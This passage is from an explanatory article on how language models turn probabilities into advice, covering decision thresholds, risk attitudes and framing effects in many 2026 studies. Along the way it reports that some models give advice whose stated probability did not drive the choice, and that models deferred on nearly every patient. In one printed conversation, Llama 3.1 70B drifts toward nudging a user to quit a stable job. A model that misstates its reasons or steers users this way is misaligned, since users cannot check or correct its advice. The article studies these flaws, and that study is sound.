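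Rewarding good decisions, by contrast, produced the largest drop in regret when the model chose without first stating a probability. But its stated probabilities hardly improved, and much of the benefit vanished when it had to state one before choosing. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut from evidence to action. If so, it would usually give good advice but a misleading reason for it, and users couldn't fix bad advice by correcting the stated probability, because the model hadn't used it.

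Splitting the training between the two goals worked nearly as well in either format, so it is the best of the four options for a chatbot whose users may ask for a number, a recommendation or both. The gains carried over to thresholds that were not in the training data and to problems with a third option, deferring the decision. Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model, showed broadly the same pattern.

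Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues instead trained models to act on their own probability estimates, without trying to make the estimates more accurate. They showed each model the probability it had given before seeing any stakes and the action that this probability implied under the stated costs. Some models learned to answer directly and others to write out the calculation. After learning to write it out, the three best models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases presented in a familiar way.

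Training on some subjects helped almost as much on new ones, but it helped less with new presentations. When training included nothing resembling a bet or a trade, for example, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of such cases, which was better than before training but far from reliable. The ability to keep the estimate steady, by contrast, carried over easily to new presentations but less well to new subjects.

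This method makes a model consistent with itself but not more accurate. If a model estimates that the student has a 5% chance of dropping out, it will learn to recommend holding off every time, even if that estimate is wrong.

You et al. found another way in which lower regret can mislead. Fine-tuning three models on the consultation task cut their regret by 59% to 87%. But the models also became more likely to change their choices when expert accuracy and price varied in ways that left the expected score of consulting the same. This happened in 11% to 31% of the groups of such conditions after training, up from 5% to 10% before. Some of the increase could arise because the trained models were closer to the dividing line, where small differences in wording change the choice. On a different set of questions, a simple program that applied the rule by comparing the two expected scores earned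 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices, using the same answers.

For a personal decision, the user can do that program's job. Once a chatbot has given a probability and the user has roughly estimated how bad each of the two mistakes would be, the comparison takes one division.

### When nobody states the costs

Most people who ask for advice don't say how bad each possible mistake would be, so a model that recommends something anyway has in effect decided that for them. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, inferred how models weigh the possible mistakes in emergency triage, the decision whether to send a patient to hospital at once. They asked models separately for the chance of an emergency and for a recommendation. A model that refers patients whenever its own estimate is above about 9% behaves as though missing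 an emergency were ten times as bad as a needless visit.

An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of clear emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of other patients to hospital. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was very good at ranking cases by urgency, as were the other models tested, which suggests that the errors were not due to poor medical knowledge. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

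An odd preference doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's recommendations, because the service caught fewer emergencies than would be possible using GPT-5-mini's estimates at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers also couldn't rerun the service as it was or see its hidden instructions. The main analysis contains just 64 emergencies, which are variations on a smaller number of cases written by physicians.

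Other models had different defaults, which also changed with the amount of reasoning. So two chatbots that agree about the chance of a heart attack might give someone with chest pain different advice, and neither answer would show why.

Stating the costs helps some models more than others. GPT-5.4 followed the requested cost ratio closely even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so with reasoning on. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction, but by less than asked, particularly at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1. GPT-5-mini barely adjusted without reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced their models here with newer ones.

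Asking a model to describe its own priorities is less useful. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred the trade-offs implied by the medical choices of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, then asked the models what trade-offs they would make. All three struggled to describe the trade-off that explained their choices, and to adopt one that the prompt specified. Models seem to be getting better at adopting a stated trade-off, judging by GPT-5.4's triage results, although the diagnosis tasks were harder in one respect because models could also defer. There is no similar sign yet that models are getting better at describing their own trade-offs. A user can get better evidence by asking for the recommendation twice, once with each mistake described as the serious one. If the answer doesn't change, either the probability settles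 the decision in both cases or the model isn't taking into account which mistake is worse.

An adviser could instead point out what is missing. In the training study, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the problems with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. In the student's case, for instance, they replaced the cost of unneeded support with a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was to give the probability, name the missing cost and make no recommendation.

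Before training, models that answered directly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases, while always replying "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. After training, Gemma 4 E2B got this right in 85% of cases and the other five models in at least 93%. Training also improved their decisions on complete problems, but they still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of those problems, and four of the six did worse at applying them than their untrained versions did when prompted to reason in steps. The models did better when one trained model checked whether the costs were there and passed complete problems to another trained only to decide. For five of the six models, this arrangement got 88% to 99% of cases fully right.

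Good advice doesn't always require knowing how bad each possible mistake would be. If the chance is 95%, acting is right unless acting needlessly would be more than 19 times as bad as failing to act when needed, and the adviser can usually rule that out. When the chance is 9%, as in the job offer, modest changes in how bad the mistakes would be reverse the answer, so the adviser should ask what losing 60,000 would mean to the person before recommending anything.

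### Is a stated probability a belief?

Splitting regret into a part due to belief and a part due to choice assumes that the probability a model reports is its belief. The reported probability might instead be plausible text with little connection to how the model produces its recommendation. Sun and colleagues don't claim to rule this out, and treat the reported probability as something they can observe and use.

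*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests of whether a model's decisions follow from its stated probabilities, without needing to know how bad the model considers each kind of error. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease each, and diagnoses it in only some of them. If the model based its diagnoses only on that 30%, the patients it diagnosed should have the disease no more often than the rest. If half of the diagnosed patients have it and only a fifth of the others do, the model's diagnoses used information that its 30% estimate left out. A higher stated chance should also never make a diagnosis less likely.

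The researchers applied these tests to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained information missing from the stated probability, though usually only a little. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability improved predictions of who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and 15% for Llama. In nine of the combinations, the models were clearly more willing to diagnose when they stated a higher probability, and only Llama on fever clearly broke the rule.

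Failing either test shows that no rational decision-maker who really believed the stated probability would have behaved that way, however they weighed the possible outcomes. Passing is less informative, because a model that chose at random and reported random numbers would pass the test for left-out information, and one that deliberately and consistently misreported its estimate could pass both.

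Smolin and Wilder start from *interpretationism*, the philosophical position that a system has a belief if assuming it does predicts its actions well. They asked nine models 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and others about decisions. The cases concerned kidney disease, who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's stated probability alone did over 90% as well as the number inferred from all the answers. Both predicted the answers of weaker models much less well.

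Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept these results and still deny that a model believes anything. For someone taking advice, it matters more whether a model's stated probability predicts what it will recommend. If it does, the user can dispute a chatbot's estimate of 9%, for example, and expect the recommendation to change with it. These results suggest that stated probabilities mostly predict the recommendations of strong models but often don't for weak ones.

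A model's probability estimate also seems to vary from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A user who gets a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another may be relying on two different estimates, and can avoid this by asking for both in the same conversation. When Sun and colleagues asked for both together, GPT-5.5's choices matched its stated probabilities slightly more often, at 99.8% against 98.4% with medium reasoning. But a model that has just stated a probability may fit its recommendation to that number, so agreement within one conversation is weak evidence that the estimate was good.

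## Whose attitude to risk the advice follows

A decision threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, and people who agree on every probability can still disagree about that. Any recommendation an adviser makes therefore relies on an attitude to risk, either the user's or the adviser's default.

### A sure sum against a gamble

Suppose someone can have 50,000 for certain or toss a coin for 100,000. Both options have an expected value of 50,000. A person who prefers the certain sum is *risk-averse*, one who doesn't mind which they get is *risk-neutral*, and one who prefers the coin is *risk-seeking*. The *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that the person finds as good as the gamble, measures how strong the aversion is.

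Two people might both value every doubling of their money equally, the rule applied earlier to the job offer. The coin toss is worth about 29,000 to the one with savings of 20,000 and about 48,800 to the one with savings of a million. If the sure offer drops to 40,000, the first should take it and the second should toss the coin, so a chatbot that gave both the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them.

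Needs and temperament can also justify different choices. Someone with 20,000 who needs 110,000 for an operation would still fall short with a sure 50,000, and may sensibly choose the coin. If two people have the same savings and needs, one may still have more reason to avoid uncertainty because they lose sleep over it.

### Odds stated outright and odds learned from samples

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models three pairs of options, each worded once as gains and once as losses. One pair was an 80% chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500, and another was a 33% chance of 100 against a 34% chance of 96. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from which the model had to infer them. The researchers gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States, and compared both the models and the people with a hypothetical chooser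 who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff.

The models that reason before answering (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much as the payoff maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5, and their choices often depended on which option came first. People's correlation was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to stray from expected value. No model closely resembled people, though Claude Haiku 4.5 came nearest, at 0.42.

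When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated odds, the conversational models' choices moved much further from those that maximise expected payoff. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 barely moved, although most of the smaller open reasoning models did. People's choices moved closer to expected value. Some change is reasonable, because 20 payoffs can't distinguish a 33% chance from a 34% one. But users often describe past outcomes ("most of my friends who went freelance did fine"), and a model answering without reasoning mode may handle those less consistently than a percentage.

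The researchers compared open models with and without mathematical training and concluded that this training largely accounts for the split. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, chose like the conversational models, while its mathematical version chose like the payoff maximiser.

Comparing models with a payoff maximiser treats risk neutrality as the definition of rational choice, which is a poor standard for advice. A person who values each doubling of their money equally and has less than about 2,300 in savings should take the certain 3,500, so a model that always prefers the gamble gives that person bad advice, even though it is consistent. Three pairs of gambles are also too few to measure an attitude to risk. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of a standard formula for human choice and estimated people's attitude to risk at 0.87 with one and 0.04 with the other, where 1 means risk neutrality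 and values near 0 mean extreme risk aversion.

### Near-optimal, and unlike people

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion with older models. It tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on three laboratory tasks, and 120 students in Xi'an also did each task.

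In one task, players draw 80 times from four decks of cards without knowing that two of them lose points in the long run. All five models beat the students and learned faster. But the students drew about equally from the two good decks, while each model clearly favoured one of them. In another task, players sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Every model except DeepSeek sorted more cards correctly than the students. Those models mostly erred by sticking to the old rule, whereas the students' errors were mostly random. A model can therefore be near-optimal and still learn differently from a person, because similar scores can come from different strategies and different mistakes.

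The third task involves risk directly. A coin lies under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players choose a colour and stake between 5% and 95% of their points on it. The models almost always chose the more common colour, while the students often did not when the split was close. The students staked little when the split was six to four and more as the odds improved, but the models adjusted their stakes much less. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini staked around 90% whatever the odds, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked under 30%.

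Li and colleagues define the optimal strategy as staking 95% every time, because it has the highest expected score. Consider a player with 1,000 points who plays ten rounds at six to four and wins six of them:

- staking 95% each time leaves less than one point;
- staking 25% each time leaves about 1,200.

The average result of staking 95% is still far higher, at about 5,700, because a few very lucky players finish with enormous scores. Someone who values each doubling of their score equally would stake about 20% when the odds of winning are six to four and 80% when they are nine to one. The students' habit of adjusting their stakes is closer to that than the boldest models' play, and it would be much better advice for a person staking their savings.

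Li and colleagues also told GPT-4o to play a risk-taking or a risk-averse character, but its behaviour stayed broadly the same. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), by contrast, GPT, Gemini and Llama changed their answers to an investor questionnaire considerably when assigned different risk tolerances. Models may therefore be better at describing an attitude to risk than at acting on it.

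### Whether gambles predict advice

People don't ask chatbots for advice in the form of laboratory gambles, so it matters whether a model's choices between gambles carry over to the advice it gives. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested this on 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models filled in questionnaires about their willingness to take risks, chose between lotteries and sure sums, and replied to more than 500 dilemmas that people had written. In one, a person considering paying to retrain for a new career feared wasting money, "which will affect me and my wife". Another model then judged which of two replies was riskier.

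A model's questionnaire answers predicted how risky its advice was, but its lottery choices did not. Similarly, among 254 participants who rated replies to their own dilemmas, questionnaire answers predicted whether they preferred bolder or more cautious advice, but choices in lotteries with real payouts did not. The results from Ge and colleagues and from Li and colleagues are therefore good evidence of whether a model can compare gambles, but weak evidence of whether it will tell someone to leave a job.

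Chatbots differ in how bold their advice is. Fish and colleagues used Grok 4.20 as an example of a relatively risk-seeking model and GPT-5.6 Terra as a relatively risk-averse one, so a person who picks a chatbot also picks an attitude to risk, probably without knowing it. It is unclear how stable these attitudes are. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models with 100 people on tasks that included flying a drone and managing investments, and found consistent attitudes in only some of the models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, to differing degrees, when choosing a portfolio. But the models' preferences shifted with the prompt, and the presence of other options affected choices that it should not have. Buchanan and Foster also showed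 that fine-tuning can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, so a company could set it deliberately.

### Telling a model to use someone else's preferences

If a model has a default attitude to risk, the user can try to replace it. Yamin and colleagues measured how well this works for diagnosis. They inferred from a model's diagnoses how heavily it weighed a missed disease, a false alarm and deferring the decision against each other. They then stated different weights in the prompt and inferred the model's weights again.

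The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Suppose a model treats both mistakes as equally bad, and a user says that a missed disease is four times as bad. The threshold for acting should fall from 50% to 20%. A model that moves only to a ratio of two acts above 33%, so it gives the wrong advice to a patient with a 25% chance of disease. The table shows how each model responded. It also shows how well each model's decisions, before anyone tried to change them, matched the costs it described and the costs inferred from its behaviour.

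| Model | Decisions matching the costs it described | Decisions matching the inferred costs | What it did more often than the others when given new costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | landed close to the target |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | moved the right way, but too little |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | moved the wrong way |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | moved too far |

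The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. Even GPT-5 on high reasoning moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. Newer models seem better at this, judging by GPT-5.4's triage results.

In some settings the models deferred on almost every patient, as though any mistake were unacceptable and deferring had no downside. Adding a probability to the prompt, even the model's own earlier estimate, made them more decisive. So a user who gives a figure such as 9% may change how the model weighs the outcomes as well as its estimate of how likely they are.

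### A stable job or independent work

A single instruction may also wear off. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a simulated user, in which each side could favour one of two opposed values. In one scenario, the user asks whether to keep a stable job or do something more independent but less financially predictable. The assistants were Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity scored the values in each reply.

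Without instructions, all three assistants leaned towards independence over security. When the simulated user pressed for security, the replies moved that way but on average still favoured independence. The researchers then steered the assistant towards one value while the user pressed for the opposing one, using two pairs of values and four steering methods. The side that matched the model's own leaning won in 39 of 48 cases, whether it was the user or the assistant.

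Both Llama models also drifted back towards independence within ten turns, even when the system prompt told the assistant to favour security and the user wanted security too, though Qwen did not. Directly altering the models' internal activity kept them steered more reliably, but pushing them towards security this way often made their replies degenerate into repetition.

In one printed conversation, the drift occurred without any steering. Llama 3.1 70B began neutrally, saying that the choice "depends on your personal priorities and risk tolerance". By its sixth reply, it said that the financial cost of leaving could be mitigated, while the psychological harm of staying was harder to recover from. The user then wondered whether boredom was making them romanticise the struggle, and the model reassured them that their dissatisfaction sounded genuine. It returned to money only when the user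 mentioned an empty bank account. The printed exchange contains no estimate of the chance that the new work would fail.

This is a single run of an old model, and simulated users may push differently from real ones. The classifier is only moderately accurate, and the researchers didn't check it against human judgements of the conversations. The 39 of 48 result is better evidence than any one transcript, but it comes from models well behind Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

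### What an adviser should do

Maximising expected value is sound advice when the stakes are small. In a coin toss for 100 instead of 100,000, the person with 20,000 in savings values the gamble at 49.94 and the millionaire at almost exactly 50, so their attitudes to risk hardly matter. Someone who follows the rule through hundreds of such choices will very probably come out ahead. The rule is much harder to defend for a large, one-off choice such as the job offer. The average would be a fair measure there only if the few people who collected a payout compensated everyone who lost money.

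One option is to follow the user's stated preferences, since users have to live with the result and only they know what a loss would mean to them. Fish and colleagues give this approach some support with their finding that people's self-descriptions predict the advice they like. But people can like advice that doesn't suit them, and their self-descriptions change. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that about four in ten people choose a different statement when they answer the same survey question about investment risk a couple of years later. *One Size Fits None* (2026) notes that investors overstate their risk tolerance in rising markets and understate it after losses. It adds that financial advisers must assess a client's capacity to bear a loss as well as their willingness, while chatbots attend almost entirely to willingness.

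A model can also misjudge what a person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various items, and what payment would make that person indifferent to swapping one item for another. The payment for a swap should equal the difference between what the person would pay for each item, but the models' answers did not fit any single set of preferences.

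An adviser can question the user's stated attitude to risk by asking how many months they could manage without income, or by pointing out that "I'm fine with risk" here means accepting a 91% chance of losing 60,000. The danger is that the model replaces a doubtful answer with its own default. *Same Person, Different Advice* found that when models were told that clients' answers were unreliable, they moved every client towards a generic middle allocation, when they should have relied more on each client's other circumstances. Questions about facts, such as savings and dependants, carry less of this danger than arguments about how the user ought to feel.

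A chatbot could decline to choose an attitude to risk, since it bears none of the consequences and, with hundreds of millions of users, could push many of them towards the same attitude. But Llama declined to choose in its first reply and still leaned towards independence midway through the conversation, until the user returned to money. Declining also leaves people who can't afford a professional without the calculation they came for.

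An adviser can also do the calculation and leave the choice with the user. For the job offer, it can compare the 9% chance of a payout with the two break-even chances, about 7% for someone who could easily absorb the loss and 13% for a cautious person with no savings, and ask which description fits the user better.

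## How the wording of the odds changes the advice

A 9% chance of a payout is also a 91% chance of no payout, so an adviser who reasons from the odds should recommend the same thing for either wording. A *framing effect* is a change in advice caused by describing the same odds in different words. Psychologists found the effect in people more than forty years ago, and many language models show it too.

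### The disease problem

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman published a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between

- a programme that saves 200 people for certain;
- a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and otherwise saving nobody.

In the other version, 400 people die under the sure programme, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. The outcomes are the same in both versions, yet people tend to choose the sure programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

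Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed an explanation, *prospect theory*, in 1979. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. "Saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, so every survivor is a gain. "Die" makes no deaths the reference point, so every victim is a loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain or loss feels as large as the square root of the number of people:

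- Saving 200 for certain feels like √200, or 14.1. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 feels like 24.5 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so the sure programme is more attractive.
- Losing 400 for certain feels like 20. A two-in-three chance of losing 600 feels like 24.5 × 2/3, or 16.3, so the gamble hurts less.

Any curve that flattens in the same way gives the same pair of choices. Valuing every doubling of money equally also produces a curve that flattens, but it applies to a person's total money, which doesn't depend on how anyone describes an offer. Someone who follows that rule is cautious however the offer is worded, whereas the wording can lead someone who fits prospect theory toward either caution or risk.

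### Models facing the same choice

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems of this kind in November. Each problem had 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option saved a third of them. The gamble had a one-in-three chance of saving everything in two of the problems, and an uncertain chance of between 10% and 50% in the other two. Neither option was correct in general, so the useful measure is the share of sure choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.

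The researchers also tested whether more information shrinks the gap. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
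| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, Llama took the sure option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. The cards seem to help most models, but Chandramouli and Gernand give several reasons to discount the improvement. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so they could push a model towards the sure option whatever the wording. Some cards also restated the outcomes in the opposite terms, so a model could see both wordings before it chose. The prompt without cards also had a different format. GPT-4o mini's gap between the two wordings was larger with four cards than with none, so a user can't rely on extra background to cancel the effect.

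Paraphrasing the problems also changed the gap without cards by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, even though the paraphrases kept every number and the gain or loss wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak problem worded in terms of deaths, which is very close to the published version. The models may have been giving the textbook answer, as they did with disguised puzzles, or reacting to the mention of people dying.

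The study also included 198 students. When they opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain problems and 49% in the loss problems. But each topic appeared in only one wording and the gain problems always came first, so this gap isn't comparable with the models' gaps.

All six models answered without reasoning mode, and all are well behind Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. In the gambles that Ge and colleagues used, reasoning models, unlike conversational models, were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording. The gaps above are therefore weak evidence about how a model would answer if it worked out the expected values first.

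### The same odds in a request for advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests requests that are much closer to what people ask chatbots than choosing a programme for 600 strangers. The team selected and refined 240 scenarios from candidates generated by GPT-5, with 60 each in health, finance, education or career, and legal or consumer rights. Each scenario was presented with four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each in three wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

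In one scenario, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. The gain wording gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, the loss wording gives a 40% chance that there won't be one, and a neutral wording gives the "estimated probability of a positive outcome". Each prompt had its own conversation. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain, rate the risk of the action and its own confidence from 1 to 5, and give a brief reason.

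Across seven models, the recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% of cases were reversals between yes and no, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, a model was uncertain under gain wording and said no under loss wording. In another 681, it said yes under gain wording and was uncertain under loss wording. Loss wording therefore made the advice more discouraging in at least 92% of the changes.

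| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes-no reversal | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the seven models, raises the average. The other six average about 27%, still more than one recommendation in four.

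Loss wording raised the risk rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. The rise is very roughly proportional to the chance of failure, so models may be reacting to the size of the failure percentage in the prompt. If the pattern continues below 20%, wording would matter even more for the job offer, which has a 9% chance of a payout.

The models' ratings of their own answers could be meaningless, so three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model or wording had produced each one. On average, they judged that loss wording made the action look riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and the advice more directive (3.55 against 3.23). They agreed with each other only moderately, but the models' own risk ratings differed in the same direction.

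### Ruling out chance and odd phrasing

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model's answer changes when the prompt stays the same. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran every version three times on GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss wordings disagreed 34.3% of the time, so chance explains at most about a fifth of the disagreement. The researchers used a setting that keeps random variation low, and an ordinary chatbot's answers would probably vary more.

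The conversational versions changed the recommendation about as often as the original templates (34.2% against 36.8%), which suggests that stiff phrasing didn't cause the effect. The results for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6% of the full set of cases but only 14.1% of the conversational ones, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 22.8% to 32.0%. The choice of scenarios may explain some of this, but the instability is a good reason not to pick a chatbot by its place in the table.

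GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can both reason before answering, yet each changed about a third of its recommendations in the full set. Reasoning models are steadier in laboratory gambles, probably because a gamble states every payoff, so a model can calculate that two descriptions are equal. The start-up prompt gives a 60% chance of "a positive financial outcome" but doesn't say how much the user might gain or lose. Without those amounts, a model can't calculate an expected value, so the wording can influence its answer more. Zhang and colleagues also capped most models' answers at 1,500 tokens, which may have cut reasoning short.

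Without payoffs, most of these scenarios also have no correct recommendation. "Uncertain" is often the best answer, because an adviser who doesn't know what is at stake can't set a decision threshold. On that view, most of the 1,301 changes from "uncertain" to "no" replaced a defensible answer with an unsupported one.

### Rewriting the odds in one standard form

Zhang and colleagues then tested two remedies on the same 32 scenarios and three models. The first rewrote the odds before the model saw them so that one sentence gave both probabilities: a 60% chance that the action leads to a positive outcome and a 40% chance that it does not. This cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7% and removed the difference in risk ratings. The second left the odds as written and told the model to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative, which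 cut the share only to 22.8%.

After the rewriting, the gain and loss prompts are the same text, so the remaining 6.7% disagreement is close to the noise floor of 7.1%, as it would be for any model given identical prompts. The experiment does show that the effect comes from the sentence about the odds, and a company could build this rewriting step into its chatbot. But the researchers had written every such sentence from a template, which made the rewriting easy. A real user might write that "most people who try this regret it", and the program doing the rewriting would have to interpret that. The method also makes advice consistent but not necessarily good, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

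Telling a model to resist a bias doesn't reliably work in other tests either. In *CogBias*, such prompts lowered accuracy on judgement problems by 4.4% in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all older models. Users can rewrite the question themselves to include both halves of the odds ("a 60% chance it works and a 40% chance it doesn't") and what each outcome would mean for them.

### When the two descriptions are different situations

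*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that framing can have opposite effects depending on the subject. Payne gave five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, a choice between three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. The points stood for something different in each story, such as territory, market share or career advancement. The table shows how often the five models, taken together, chose the sure option.

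| Scenario | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Last minutes of a championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Trade route dispute | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

Prospect theory predicts fewer sure choices when the options are worded as losses. The models matched that prediction in the championship game and the two military confrontations, showed little effect in trade and business, and made more sure choices under loss wording in the career scenario. Payne emphasises that military scenarios produce far larger effects than civilian ones, but the championship game produced the largest effect by a wide margin.

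Payne attributes the differences to habits of judgement that models absorb from language. A simpler explanation is that the paired descriptions contain different facts. In the loss version of the career scenario, the person's industry is in decline, "with widespread layoffs and reduced opportunities", while in the gain version new fields offer room to grow. Someone whose employer may soon close has a good reason to prefer a guaranteed job. Similarly, a coach whose team is 15 points behind with two minutes left gains nothing from a sure half point, while a coach whose team is level could win with it.

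The study is therefore poor evidence of framing in the strict sense, but it is relevant to advice. One person may describe a career move as an escape, while another in the same industry describes the same move as an opportunity. These models would steer the first towards the safe job and be more accepting of a gamble by the second. o3 and the reasoning version of Claude showed this tendency no less than the other models.

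When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 treated the options as equal almost every time under both wordings. When forced to choose, they always took the sure option. However, o3's published working starts from the premise that value rises linearly with points, which makes the three options equal by definition, whatever the wording.

### Survival rates and death rates

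A surgeon can describe the same odds by saying that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians considering surgery for lung cancer. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, it recommended surgery 75% of the time when given survival rates and 12% of the time when given death rates. That 63-point gap is nearly twice the 34-point gap in earlier studies of real doctors.

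In the same study, GPT-4 was near-perfect at calculating the chance of disease from a test result and a base rate, but it still recommended different treatment when the wording of the same odds changed. A good score on probability problems therefore doesn't guarantee consistent advice. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the surgery question, though it had other biases.

Both models are several generations old. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, a later experiment, tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten medical scenarios. One model avoided six of the ten biases, and framing was not among the four that persisted across models. But that model gave inflexible recommendations where practising physicians' opinions differed. A model that always gives the same answer can pass a consistency test even if some patients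 should get different advice.

Doctors are not a safe standard for comparison here. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) covers research in which the wording of a treatment's benefits swayed doctors about as much as it swayed patients, which surprised the researchers.

### "Halves the risk"

A drug that lowers the chance of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 halves the risk. This is the *relative* reduction. The *absolute* reduction is one person in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The same drug raises the chance of avoiding a stroke from 99.8% to 99.9%. All three statements are true, but they leave very different impressions. Here are three treatments that each halve a risk:

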